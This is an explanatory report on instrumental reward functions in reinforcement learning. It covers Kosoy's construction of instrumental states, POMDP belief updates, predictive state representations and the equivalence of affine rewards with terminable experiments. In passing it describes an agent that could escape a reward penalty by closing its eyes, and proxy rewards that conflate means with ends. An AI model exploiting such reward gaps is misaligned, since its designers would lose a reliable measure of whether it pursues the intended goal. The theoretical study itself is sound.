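# Instrumental Reward Functions

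## What a reward function measures, and two meanings of "instrumental"

An instrumental reward function specifies a goal for an artificial agent that cannot directly observe how well it is doing. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries to collect as much numerical reward as it can, the agent usually receives the reward at every step or computes it from what it has observed. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2019) introduced the term for a reward that depends on how the world would respond to the agent's actions and that some experiment could measure. People also use "instrumental reward" more loosely, for a reward that a designer gives an agent for something useful only as a means to something else, such as passing a checkpoint in a race.

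### A robot on four squares

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, and its environment returns an observation after each one. The history is the full record of actions and observations so far. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a small example that can illustrate the remaining terms. A robot moves along a row of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with a star on square 3. Its two actions, EAST and WEST, move it in the intended direction 90% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. A move into the wall at either end leaves it in place. The robot observes only whether it is on the star, so squares 1, 2 and 4 look the same to it.

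In an easier version of the problem, the robot can see its square. This version is a Markov decision process (MDP), defined by $(S, A, T, R)$. $S$ is the set of states, here the four squares, and $A$ is the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, so $T(2,\text{EAST},3)=0.9$. $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier path.

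Suppose that arriving at the star pays 1 and ends the run, and that everything else pays 0. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks them by the same proportion for each step of delay: with $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. (One can also read $\gamma$ as the chance that the run continues for another step.) The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent expects from there onward if it follows a policy $\pi$:

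$$V_\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V_\pi(s').$$

Under the best policy, the robot walks toward the star from either side, and the equation gives a value of 0.87 on square 1, 0.98 on square 2 and 0.99 on square 4. The star is two moves from square 1, so the robot cannot earn any reward on its first step from there. The square still has a value of 0.87 because value includes all the reward the agent can expect from a state onward, not just the reward it receives now.

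Now take away the robot's view of its square. The problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds two ingredients: a set $O$ of possible observations, and the probability $\Pr(o\mid s',a)$ of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. A sensible robot now keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each square, and revises it by Bayes' rule after every step:

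$$b'(s') = \frac{\Pr(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that begins equally unsure among squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves EAST and sees no star, so its belief shifts to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves EAST again, still sees no star, and the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is most likely in square 4, pushing against the east wall with the star behind it. It can never rule out the other two squares, because any of its moves may have failed. The belief contains everything in the history that bears on the robot's location, so a policy can use the belief instead of the full history.

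An agent that does not know the rules of its environment can incur regret, which is how much less it earns than an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Suppose the robot has perfectly reliable motors and knows it is on square 2, but as far as it knows, there is an even chance that someone has swapped its wires so that EAST drives it west. Half the time, its first move reaches the star and earns 1. The other half, it lands on square 1, infers that the wires are swapped, and needs two more moves, which reduces the reward to 0.81. The average is 0.905. A robot that knew the wiring would always earn 1, so the regret is 0.095. Kosoy uses this averaged form, called Bayesian regret, which averages over all the environments the agent considers possible.

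The better-informed agent's knowledge can be defined in different ways. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) compares the original agent with one that sees the hidden state. Because that state never changes, the better-informed agent needs to see it only once, and regret is zero when the original agent is already certain of the state.

### What goes into the number

In the four-square example, the robot could be earning its reward for being on the star, for seeing the star, or for believing that it is on the star. The distinction makes no difference here, because the robot sees the star exactly when it stands on it, but it makes a large difference in other environments.

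Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design: A Starter Pack* (2025), compares a big spider that an animal can see with one that it has reason to think is nearby but cannot see. Both spiders are dangerous, but if the reward depends only on the latest observation, the animal is penalized only for seeing a spider and can end the penalty by closing its eyes. Byrnes argues that brains avoid this because their reward also responds to what the animal believes.

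Using more of the history helps with some goals. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that is told to shear a sheep for its wool. A single frame may not show whether the agent has sheared the sheep, so the designers of one such system built a reward model that takes in the last several frames and the text of the goal. But a history still contains only observations, so a longer one would not help if the wool never came into view.

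The hidden state is another candidate, and formally the standard one, since the $R(s,a)$ of a POMDP takes a state the agent cannot see. This is harmless for planning, because the planner has the whole model, including the rewards, and can calculate with it. But *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) points out that work on reinforcement learning in POMDPs always assumes, usually without saying so, that the observations include the rewards. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which Murphy quotes, makes the same assumption. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of "a received scalar signal", and the word "received" implies that the agent observes the reward. Murphy notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

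That leaves the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues define the reward of taking action $a$ with belief $b$ as an average over the states the agent might be in:

$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

For the robot that has twice moved EAST without finding the star, a third EAST has an expected immediate reward of 0.22 and WEST has 0.68, so it should turn around. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent with a correct model assigns each state its true probability, which makes $\rho$ the true expected reward. This answers the objection that the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing it is in a good place, but only if the model is correct. A robot with a wrong map would count reward for squares it has never reached. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) still uses this construction, for agents that must track progress through a task with unreliable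 sensors, and weights each possible step of progress by its probability.

### Goals that reach past the senses

Kosoy imagines a woman in Dominica who gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually doesn't see the gift's effect when it happens, and she may never see it. A reward function defined on her observations could reward her for seeing a receipt or a letter of thanks, but she wants neither of these. A paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical machine whose only goal is more paperclips, has the same difficulty with paperclips outside the range of its sensors. In both cases the reward is unobserved, meaning that the agent does not perceive it when it is earned. An experiment may still reveal it, for example by counting the paperclips or testing the villagers for malaria. Kosoy also has in mind a practical case where designers might want an agent that learns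 how well it is doing by asking people. Such an agent cannot ask continuously, because every question uses resources.

Reinforcement learning theory mostly assumes that these cases don't arise. Kosoy's 2023 status report on her research program, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, calls a utility function on direct observations "insufficiently general" and considers the obvious fix of replacing the true reward with its expected value given what the agent has observed. This replacement is a more general form of $\rho$, and it preserves one important quantity, the expected total reward of every policy.

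Replacing the number of lives saved with the donor's expectation of that number does not preserve regret. A rival who knows from the start which charities work would save more lives than the donor, and the difference is the donor's regret. Suppose both are instead scored by the number of lives the donor would expect to have been saved, given what each has observed. The rival's extra knowledge of what happens in Africa no longer raises the rival's score, because the score depends on the donor's own uncertainty. We may therefore learn little about lives saved from a guarantee of low regret on the replacement reward.

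The status report adds two further objections. First, proofs about learning need assumptions about the reward function, and an assumption that is natural for a count of paperclips may be hard to justify as a condition on camera images. Second, agents with different senses have different observations, so if each agent's goal is a function of its own observations, there is no shared basis for saying that two agents want the same thing. This last objection is probably the most serious for anyone who hopes to build machines that share human goals.

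Going back to rewarding the hidden state directly is a problem because a state is a label in somebody's model. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) observes that agent and environment exchange only actions and observations. The agent has to construct its states from these, and a person judging the agent may construct quite different ones. Kosoy instead attaches rewards to instrumental states, which are situations described entirely by the probabilities of what the agent would observe under every course of action.

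### Ends and means

Whatever a reward function takes as its input, someone has to decide what it should reward. In chess this is easy. Van Roy assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to every other. Winning is a terminal goal, which a player wants for itself, while keeping the queen is an instrumental goal, which a player wants only because it helps to win. An undecided position with the queen safe has a reward of 0 but may have a high value, like square 1 in the robot example.

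People rarely have such a clear scoring rule. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes by watching her choose. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Perhaps she doesn't care for sweet food and enjoys vegetables more. Or perhaps she wants to be healthy and believes vegetables will help, in which case she may dislike eating them. Vegetables have a high reward in the first case, but in the second their reward may be negative even though their value is high.

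Alice's choice looks the same either way, but the assistant should respond differently depending on her reason for it. If she enjoys vegetables, it should cook them more often. If she would rather have ice cream, it should look for a healthier kind. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys vegetables will keep serving her a dish she eats only for the sake of something else, and will never look for a better way to get her what she wants. Marklund and colleagues say that common methods of learning rewards from human choices tend to make this mistake. The resulting proxy reward, which is the reward the agent trains on, mixes what people want with what they expect to lead to it. They call this fault conflation.

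### Which sense of the word

The phrase "instrumental reward" can therefore mean two things. In Kosoy's sense, the reward function takes as its input how the world would respond to the agent, which some experiment could measure, so it may help to think of a measuring instrument. In the loose sense, which uses "instrumental" as in "instrumental goal", the agent is rewarded for something that is useful only because it leads to something else. From here on, this report uses "instrumental reward function" only in Kosoy's sense and calls the other kind of reward a "reward for means".

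The two meanings can apply separately or together. Suppose an aid program earns reward for the number of people in a distant village who are free of malaria, which a team could determine with blood tests. This reward function is instrumental in Kosoy's sense, but it rewards an end. A chess program that earns a point for every turn its queen survives is rewarded for a means, and describing that reward doesn't require Kosoy's mathematics because the board is fully visible. If the aid program is instead rewarded for the number of mosquito nets hanging in the village's bedrooms, both meanings apply, because someone has to go to the village to count the nets, and the nets matter only because they help prevent malaria.

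## Describing the world by how it responds to the agent

A POMDP already contains hidden states, so a designer can reward an agent for something it cannot see by attaching the reward to those states. The designer would write a model that includes the villagers and their health, assign a reward to each state, and leave the agent to work out which state it is in. But Kosoy shows with a very small example that if the agent also has to learn how its actions affect the hidden states, it may never learn anything about how well it is doing.

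### A reward that leaves no trace

Kosoy's Example 1 has three hidden states, $s_0$, $s_-$ and $s_+$, with rewards of 1/2, 0 and 1. The agent knows these rewards. It starts in $s_0$ and has two actions, $a_-$ and $a_+$, and it considers two hypotheses about what they do. Under hypothesis $T_+$, $a_+$ always leads to $s_+$ and $a_-$ always leads to $s_-$. Under $T_-$, the effects are swapped. The agent receives the same observation after every action, whatever state it has reached.

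If $T_+$ is true, the agent should always take $a_+$, and if $T_-$ is true, it should always take $a_-$. But both hypotheses give the single observation a probability of 1 at every step, so no amount of experience can favor one over the other. Example 1 is nearly the same problem as that of the robot with the possibly swapped wires, but with the star invisible. The robot needed only one move to learn whether its wires were swapped, because it could see whether it had reached the star.

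Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that knows the true hypothesis earns 1/2 at the start and 1 at every later step:

$$\tfrac12+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=0.5+9=9.5.$$

An agent that doesn't know which action leads to $s_+$ has an even chance of reaching it whichever action it takes. Its expected reward is therefore 1/2 at every step, for a discounted total of $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$, and its regret is 4.5.

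Increasing the discount factor $\gamma$ does not help the agent in Example 1. Multiplying the regret by $1-\gamma$ gives an average shortfall per step, which is $\gamma/2$ here. The shortfall is 0.45 when $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.495 when $\gamma=0.99$, and it approaches one half as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the agent could learn, the shortfall would instead fall toward zero, because a long future leaves time to profit from early experiments.

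Such failures usually come from traps, which are mistakes the agent cannot undo. For example, an agent that must choose between two doors, one of which locks behind it forever, may learn which one locks only after it has gone through it. Example 1 has no traps, since one correct action takes the agent from $s_-$ to $s_+$ at any time. The agent also knows which states are good. It fails only because nothing it can observe depends on whether it is in a good state.

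### Why averaging the reward does not help

The repair already tried on the donor's gift replaces the hidden reward with its expected value, given the history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$ER(h)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,R(s)\mid h\,].$$

Here $s$ is the current hidden state, and the average covers the agent's uncertainty about both the state and which hypothesis is true. The agent can compute $ER$ from what it has seen, so the problem now looks like ordinary reinforcement learning.

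The repair preserves every policy's expected total reward because averaging the reward within each history, and then over histories, gives the same result as averaging it all at once. An agent can therefore safely use the repair if it only needs to pick the best policy given its present beliefs.

Example 1 illustrates the effect on regret. With even odds, $ER$ is 1/2 after every history, so knowing which action leads to $s_+$ gives the informed agent no extra reward.

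| Discounted total, with $\gamma=0.9$ | Hidden reward $R$ | Repaired reward $ER$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows the true hypothesis | 9.5 | 5 |
| Agent that does not | 5 | 5 |
| Regret | 4.5 | 0 |

The repair removes the regret without making the agent any better off. This also happens when the odds are not even. If the agent gives $T_+$ a probability of 0.8, it should always take $a_+$, for an expected hidden reward of $0.5+9\times0.8=7.7$. The informed agent expects 9.5, so the regret is 1.8. Under the repaired reward, even an agent that knows $T_-$ is true does best by taking $a_+$, because $ER$ gives 0.8 for that action and 0.2 for the other. Both agents then score 7.7 and the regret is again zero. A proof that some algorithm has low regret on $ER$ would hold here for an agent that is always in the worst state.

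Kosoy also mentions a computational drawback. The hidden reward may be a simple function of the state even though its expected value is a complicated function of the whole history. A general-purpose learning algorithm that receives only the complicated function cannot exploit the simple structure behind it.

Kosoy concludes from the example that the reward function itself is at fault, because it gives $s_-$ and $s_+$ different rewards even though no experiment could tell them apart. Kosoy compares this to a donor who cares about the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity, in a world that behaves the same way whether or not the deity exists. The donor cannot see the people the Against Malaria Foundation helps either, but someone can go and measure how they are doing.

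One may reasonably object to Kosoy's restriction on the grounds that people can care about things they can never check. The mathematics allows this, and the agent with the 0.8 belief has a sensible best action. The restriction is better understood as a limit accepted for the sake of learnability. If a reward function gives different values to states that no experiment can tell apart, there is in general no guarantee that the agent will learn to do well by it, however long it tries. Kosoy therefore considers lifting the restriction in settings where such a guarantee is already out of reach.

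### Building an instrumental state

Kosoy rules out such rewards from the start by assigning rewards to instrumental states, which are built from the agent's actions and observations alone, instead of to hidden states. The construction fixes the sets of actions $A$ and observations $O$, then proceeds by the number of future steps described.

With zero steps there is nothing to predict, so there is only one possible description. The space of zero-step instrumental states, $IS_0$, is a single point.

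A one-step instrumental state gives the probability of each observation after each action. The robot on four squares has two actions, EAST and WEST, and two observations, star and no star, so its state needs only two numbers, the probability of seeing the star after moving EAST and the probability of seeing it after moving WEST. The point $(0.9, 0.1)$ means that the robot will see the star 90% of the time if it moves EAST and 10% if it moves WEST. Square 2, just west of the star, is at this point, and square 4 is at $(0.1, 0.9)$.

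Each of the two numbers can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of the other, so $IS_1$ is a square. Its corners are the four worlds in which each action's result is certain. Some points in the square are mixtures of the corners in several ways. The center, $(0.5, 0.5)$, lies halfway between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and also halfway between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. $IS_1$ is therefore not a simplex, unlike the set of probability distributions over a finite list. In a simplex, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron, every point is a mixture of the corners in exactly one way.

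These two mixtures correspond to different stories about the world. In the first story, a coin toss has decided whether the star appears after every move or after none. In the second, a coin toss has decided whether it appears only after EAST or only after WEST. An agent that moves just once sees the star half the time in either story, whichever move it makes. Since no one-step experiment can distinguish the stories, the one-step description treats them as the same. An instrumental state is thus a probability distribution over some list of basic worlds only when the agent has just one action available, in which case it reduces to a distribution over sequences of observations.

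An agent with two moves can tell the two stories apart. If it moves EAST and sees the star, it will also see the star after moving WEST under the first story, but not under the other. A two-step description therefore has to include what the world would be like after each possible first result.

Kosoy does this by recursion. Suppose we already have the $n$-step states. An $(n+1)$-step state $\theta$ then contains an entry for every action $a$ and observation $o$:

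$$\theta_{ao}=(\lambda_{ao}\,v_{ao},\ \lambda_{ao}),\qquad \sum_{o}\lambda_{ao}=1\ \text{ for each } a.$$

The number $\lambda_{ao}$ is the probability of observing $o$ after taking $a$, and $v_{ao}$ is the agent's $n$-step instrumental state after that action and observation. The entry stores the product $\lambda_{ao}v_{ao}$ rather than $v_{ao}$ alone, which is useful in two ways.

When $\lambda_{ao}=0$, the whole entry is zero, which removes predictions about what would follow an impossible observation. For example, the robot cannot reach the star in one move from square 1, so its instrumental state there includes no prediction about what would happen after such a move. No experiment could distinguish two descriptions that differed only in that prediction.

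It also makes mixtures behave correctly. Suppose there is an even chance that the robot is on square 2 or square 4, and it moves EAST and sees no star. From square 2 this has a probability of 0.1, because the robot must have slipped back to square 1, where the one-step state is $(0,0)$. From square 4 it has a probability of 0.9, and the robot is still against the east wall, where the one-step state is $(0.1,0.9)$. The scaled entries add up to

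$$0.5\times0.1\times(0,0)+0.5\times0.9\times(0.1,0.9)=(0.045,\,0.405),$$

with a total probability of 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives $(0.09, 0.81)$, the right prediction for a robot that is now 90% sure of being on square 4. Simply averaging the two possible next states would have given $(0.05, 0.45)$, which ignores the evidence in the missing star. With the scaling, Bayes' rule takes care of itself.

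The descriptions grow quickly. With two actions and two observations, a one-step state takes 2 numbers, a two-step state 10 and a three-step state 42. Deleting the last step of any $(n+1)$-step state gives an $n$-step state, and Kosoy uses this to define a description without a horizon. An infinite instrumental state is an endless sequence of finite ones, in which each state is the next one with its last step deleted. Kosoy calls the space of these $IS_\omega$. Each point in it specifies a complete environment by fixing the probability of every observation after every history that could occur.

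### What the construction guarantees

Kosoy proves four short propositions, two about finite instrumental states and two that extend them to infinite ones.

If two $n$-step instrumental states give every history the same probability under every policy, they are the same state (Proposition 1), and the same is true for $IS_\omega$ (Proposition 3). So an instrumental state contains only what the agent could find out by acting. The proof goes one step at a time, first using a policy that begins with a given action to show that the two states agree on the first observation, then using different continuations of that policy to show that they agree on everything afterward.

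"Find out" here is meant statistically. One move would not show whether the chance of seeing the star is 0.5 or 0.6. Two different instrumental states lead to different frequencies over many trials that begin in the same state, but a real agent may not be able to arrange many such trials. The propositions establish which differences an experiment could in principle reveal, but not how long it would take.

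Propositions 2 and 4 cover the case where the agent is put in state $\theta$ with probability $p$ and in state $\theta'$ otherwise. Under any policy, the agent's histories then have the same probabilities as if it were in the single instrumental state $p\theta+(1-p)\theta'$. A point between two instrumental states is therefore indistinguishable from a lottery over them, so Kosoy requires reward functions on this space to be affine, meaning that the reward of a mixture is the same mixture of the rewards.

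The robot's beliefs give an easy check. After moving EAST twice without finding the star, it assigned probabilities of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74 to squares 1, 2 and 4. Mixing their one-step states in those proportions gives

$$0.10\,(0,0)+0.16\,(0.9,0.1)+0.74\,(0.1,0.9)\approx(0.22,\,0.68).$$

These are the same 0.22 and 0.68 that the belief-based reward $\rho$ assigned to moving EAST and WEST, since the robot was rewarded for reaching the star and always sees the star when it gets there. But the pair $(0.22, 0.68)$ doesn't refer to squares, so an agent with no concept of squares could learn it by counting how often each move showed a star.

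### From hidden states to instrumental states

A designer with a POMDP in hand can translate each of its hidden states into an instrumental state. Write $T(s',o\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and produces observation $o$. Kosoy's map $I_T$ is the only one that satisfies

$$I_T(s)_{ao}=\Big(\sum_{s'}T(s',o\mid s,a)\,I_T(s'),\ \ \sum_{s'}T(s',o\mid s,a)\Big).$$

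The first part gives the instrumental states that might follow, each with its probability, and the second part is the probability of observing $o$. The equation is recursive, but one can solve it step by step, starting from the zero-step description, which is the same for every hidden state. This determines the one-step descriptions, which determine the two-step ones, and so on.

The four squares show how the map separates states that look alike. Suppose the run continues after the robot reaches the star. From square 3, where the star is, either move takes the robot off the star, so the one-step state is $(0,0)$. Square 1 also has $(0,0)$, because the star is two moves away. The map therefore merges the two squares at a depth of one, but separates them at a depth of two. If the robot moves EAST from square 1, its next one-step state is $(0.81, 0.09)$, since the star is now probably just to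 the east. If it moves EAST from square 3, the next state is $(0.18, 0.82)$, since the star is probably behind it. An instrumental state describes only future observations, so the star that the robot sees now, which is part of its history, affects the state only through what the robot would see next.

In Example 1, no depth is enough to distinguish $s_-$ from $s_+$. The only observation has probability 1 after either action, so $IS_1$ is a single point. Each entry of a two-step state then consists of that point with probability 1, so $IS_2$ is also a single point, and so is the set at every later step. The map therefore sends $s_-$, $s_+$ and $s_0$ to the same instrumental state. Any reward function on instrumental states must give all three the same reward, so it cannot express the goal that caused the problem.

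Suppose the agent in the example also has a third action, INSPECT, which leaves the hidden state unchanged and lights a lamp in $s_+$ but not in $s_-$. The two states now have different instrumental states, so a reward function may value them differently. This is true even if the agent never inspects and so perceives nothing that bears on its reward, because the definition requires only that the agent could find out.

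### An older idea in control and prediction

Researchers in machine learning had described states by their observable consequences long before Kosoy's post, for reasons unrelated to goals. Hidden states are hard to learn from data because they never appear in the data. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed replacing them with the probabilities of tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its probability is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of test probabilities from which one can calculate the probability of every other test.

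Littman and colleagues give the example of a row of five states. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, and "reset" moves it to the far right. The observation is always 0, except that a reset from the far right gives a 1. The chance that the next reset will give a 1 is 1 immediately after a reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and so on down toward 0.2. Five test probabilities, updated by a simple linear rule, are enough to track this chance exactly. A model that keeps only the last ten observations, or the last thousand, cannot do so, because the number of floats since the last reset can exceed its memory. Littman and colleagues proved more generally that any system a finite POMDP can describe has a linear list of tests, with no more tests than the smallest such POMDP has hidden states.

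Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, put all the test probabilities into one infinite table, with a row for every history and a column for every test. They regard the table as the system itself rather than a model of it. Kosoy's instrumental states are rows of this kind. If one unpacks the scaled entries of an instrumental state, each number is the probability of some test, and the infinite state lists the probabilities of all tests. Singh and colleagues also give a row for each hidden state of a POMDP, containing the probability of every test if the system starts in that state. That row contains the same information as $I_T(s)$.

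Kosoy's related-work section, which Kosoy says is based on a very cursory search, does not list the literature on predictive state representations. The two approaches have different aims. A predictive state representation keeps a few tests that are enough for a particular system, whereas Kosoy keeps all of them because the agent doesn't yet know which system it is in and its goal has to make sense in every one.

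Observable operator models, a related approach, are a few years older. Singh and colleagues trace them to work by Herbert Jaeger in 1997. *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series* (Jaeger, 2000) applies them to processes that produce observations but involve no actions. The state after a history is a function that gives the probability of every possible continuation, and each new observation acts on this function through a linear operator. Jaeger's "probability clock" is one such process, which produces the symbols a and b. Every b resets it, and during an unbroken run of a's the probability of another a rises and falls in a cycle of a little over six steps that never lines up exactly with a whole number of steps. Three numbers are enough to track the clock, but no model with a finite number of hidden states can reproduce it. The same is true of some systems with actions,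 so $IS_\omega$ contains points that no finite POMDP reaches, and a reward function on instrumental states assigns rewards to those points too.

*Discrete-time, discrete-valued observable operator models* (1998), a tutorial by Jaeger, had already extended the method to systems with actions by giving each action its own set of operators. To learn such a model from data, Jaeger describes the state by the results of one fixed sequence of actions. Singh and colleagues found that one sequence may not distinguish every state. In their counterexample, the system moves at random into one of three states, where the agent may take action $a$ or action $b$ before the system starts over. Taking $a$ gives a special observation only in state 1, and taking $b$ gives it only in state 2. As points in a square like the robot's, the three states are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. An agent that always tries $a$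 cannot distinguish states 2 and 3, and one that always tries $b$ cannot distinguish states 1 and 3. A longer sequence doesn't help, because observations after the first step carry no information about the state. The definition of an instrumental state therefore refers to every course of action, including the many that the agent will never take.

### When merging states changes the task

Littman and colleagues left out rewards because they only wanted to predict a system. Later researchers who used predictive states for control often assumed that a suitable reward could be written in terms of the tests. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, worked out when this is possible. A reward defined on hidden states can be written exactly as a linear function of the test probabilities if and only if the same weighted sum of those probabilities gives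 the reward in every hidden state. Their proof that some rewards can't be written in terms of the tests at all, even nonlinearly, uses a system with a single observation, as does Kosoy's Example 1.

In the main case study, an agent walks back and forth in a corridor of five cells, picking up a load at one end and dropping it off at the other. It can observe whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between. It earns reward for loading when it is empty and for unloading when it is loaded. The model has ten hidden states, two for each cell, because the agent may or may not be carrying a load. But the load never affects later observations, so the two states for each cell have the same test probabilities and the ten states merge into five. The closest reward that can be defined using the tests gives 0.5 at either end, loaded or not, and the best way to earn it is to walk to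 one end and stay there. Under the original reward, that policy scored 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for moving at random.

This case is harder for Kosoy's approach than the Flying Spaghetti Monster, because carrying a load from one place to another is a normal thing to want, and the agent could know whether it is loaded by remembering which end it visited last. An instrumental state leaves out the difference between the merged states because that difference shows up only in the past, not in the future. Kosoy also considers a broader class of rewards that may depend on the history. Baisero and Amato checked 63 test problems, most of them from a standard collection, and found that 8 had rewards the tests could not express. Researchers had not written these problems to make a philosophical point.

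Their own remedy is to add predictions of reward to the description of the state. The enlarged description distinguishes a loaded agent from an empty one, and in the six problems they solved, it led to policies that did as well as those from the original POMDP. It works because the planner already knows the hidden rewards and how actions lead to them, or because the rewards are visible during training, even if not later. Neither condition holds in Example 1, where the agent knows the reward of every state but not which action leads where, and no reward ever becomes visible. A fuller description would let us state the agent's goal, but the agent would still lose 4.5 to its informed rival.

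A designer who wants the agent to learn may do better to change the world than its description. If the corridor had a scale that reported the load, the loaded and empty states would correspond to different instrumental states, even if the agent seldom used the scale. The original reward could then be defined on those instrumental states.

### One description for many models

Suppose two engineers model the same robot. One uses four states, one for each square. The other uses eight because she believes each square comes in a red and a blue version, though the color doesn't affect what the robot can see or do. A reward function on the first engineer's states has no meaning in the second engineer's model until someone decides how the states correspond. A reward function $R$ on instrumental states needs no such decision, because in any model with transition probabilities $T$, the reward of hidden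 state $s$ is $R(I_T(s))$. The red and blue versions of a square have the same instrumental state as the original square, so they get the same reward. The number of hidden states in a model and the names they are given don't matter.

This is what Kosoy means by reward functions that are defined in every ontology, where an ontology is a model's inventory of what exists. If the robot replaces its model of the world with a better one, its goal is still defined. The reward may well change, but only if the new model predicts different responses to the robot's actions. The map $I_T$ does not solve the separate, harder problem of extending a goal stated in one particular model to all of $IS_\omega$.

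Two models share this description exactly when they have the same actions and observations. If one of the engineers adds a camera to the robot, its set of observations changes, and so does the space of instrumental states. A reward function for the old robot is then not a reward function for the new one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that agents with different senses have no shared basis for comparing their goals, and this objection therefore applies to instrumental states too.

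## Two equivalent definitions: a function on states and the result of an experiment

Kosoy defines instrumental reward functions in two ways for a given set of actions and observations. One definition specifies the form of the function, and the other describes how an agent could measure it. Kosoy proves in Theorem 1 that both define the same set of functions.

### A continuous affine function

By the definition in terms of shape, an instrumental reward function is a continuous affine function $R: IS_\omega\to\mathbb{R}$. It assigns a number to every infinite instrumental state, and it is affine if

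$$R(p\mu+(1-p)\nu)=p\,R(\mu)+(1-p)\,R(\nu)$$

for all instrumental states $\mu$ and $\nu$ and every probability $p$.

The square of one-step states has the simplest examples. Let $x$ be the chance that the robot on four squares sees the star after action 1, EAST, and let $y$ be the chance that it sees the star after action 2, WEST. The affine functions on the square are those of the form $c+\alpha x+\beta y$, such as

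$$R=0.2+0.5x+0.3y.$$

Square 2, at $(0.9, 0.1)$, has a reward of 0.68, and square 4, at $(0.1, 0.9)$, has a reward of 0.52. A robot that is equally likely to be on either one is at $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the reward is 0.60, halfway between the two.

Continuity matters because an infinite instrumental state describes an endless future. Two such states are close if their predictions nearly agree for many steps, however much they differ after that, so a continuous reward can give only a little weight to the distant future. The chance that the star will ever appear if the robot keeps moving EAST is affine but not continuous. This chance is 1 in a world where the star first appears on step 10, and also in worlds where it first appears on step 1,000 or step 1,000,000. But as the step number grows, these worlds get closer and closer to one in which the star never appears and the chance is 0.

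Halving the weight of each successive step fixes this. If $q_n$ is the chance that the robot sees the star on its $n$th move EAST, then

$$R(\mu)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}2^{-n}q_n(\mu)$$

is continuous, because everything after step 20 adds less than a millionth to the total.

### An experiment that is certain to stop

Kosoy's other definition begins with an experiment. The agent follows a policy $\pi$ that may make random choices and that can end the experiment instead of choosing another action. The result is a finite history $h$, and a bounded function $r$ turns this record into a score. The reward of a state $\mu$ is the expected score of an experiment that begins there:

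$$R_{\pi r}(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu\pi}\,[\,r(h)\,].$$

Here $\mu\pi$ is the probability distribution over histories when the agent follows $\pi$ from $\mu$. The policy must be terminable, meaning that it stops with probability 1 in every possible environment. "Move EAST until the star appears" is not terminable, because in some environments the star never appears. "Move EAST, toss a coin, stop on heads and otherwise repeat" is terminable, even though it may take arbitrarily long to stop.

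This coin-tossing experiment measures the reward defined by the halving weights. It stops after exactly $n$ moves with probability $2^{-n}$. If the robot scores 1 for seeing the star on its last move and 0 otherwise, its expected score is therefore $\sum 2^{-n}q_n$. The experiment takes only two moves on average, even though the reward depends on an endless future.

The reward $0.2+0.5x+0.3y$ needs just one move. The robot tosses a fair coin. On heads it moves EAST and scores 1.2 if it sees the star and 0.2 if it does not. On tails it moves WEST and scores 0.8 or 0.2. Its expected score is

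$$\tfrac12(0.2+1.0x)+\tfrac12(0.2+0.6y)=0.2+0.5x+0.3y.$$

The robot has to choose its move at random because it cannot try both moves from the same position. Once it has moved EAST, it is probably on a different square. Since it tries each move only half the time, seeing the star has to add twice as much to the score as it does to the reward. This is why one of the scores is 1.2, although the reward never exceeds 1.

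The robot can avoid this by choosing EAST and WEST with odds of 5 to 3, the ratio of their weights in the reward. It then scores 1 if it sees the star and 0.2 if it does not, whichever way it moved. Seeing the star therefore adds 0.8 to the score, and multiplying this by the probability of each move gives the required weights, $\tfrac58\times0.8=0.5$ for EAST and $\tfrac38\times0.8=0.3$ for WEST.

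A single run gives a poor estimate of the reward. From square 2, the robot scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.2 with probability 0.4, but never the true value of 0.68. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The average score over a hundred runs from square 2 would typically be within about 0.04 of the true reward.

### Why the two definitions agree

By Theorem 1, the function $R_{\pi r}$ is continuous and affine for any terminable policy $\pi$ and bounded score $r$. Conversely, any continuous affine function $R$ with values between 0 and 1 equals $R_{\pi r}$ for some terminable policy $\pi$ and some score $r$ with values between −2 and 2.

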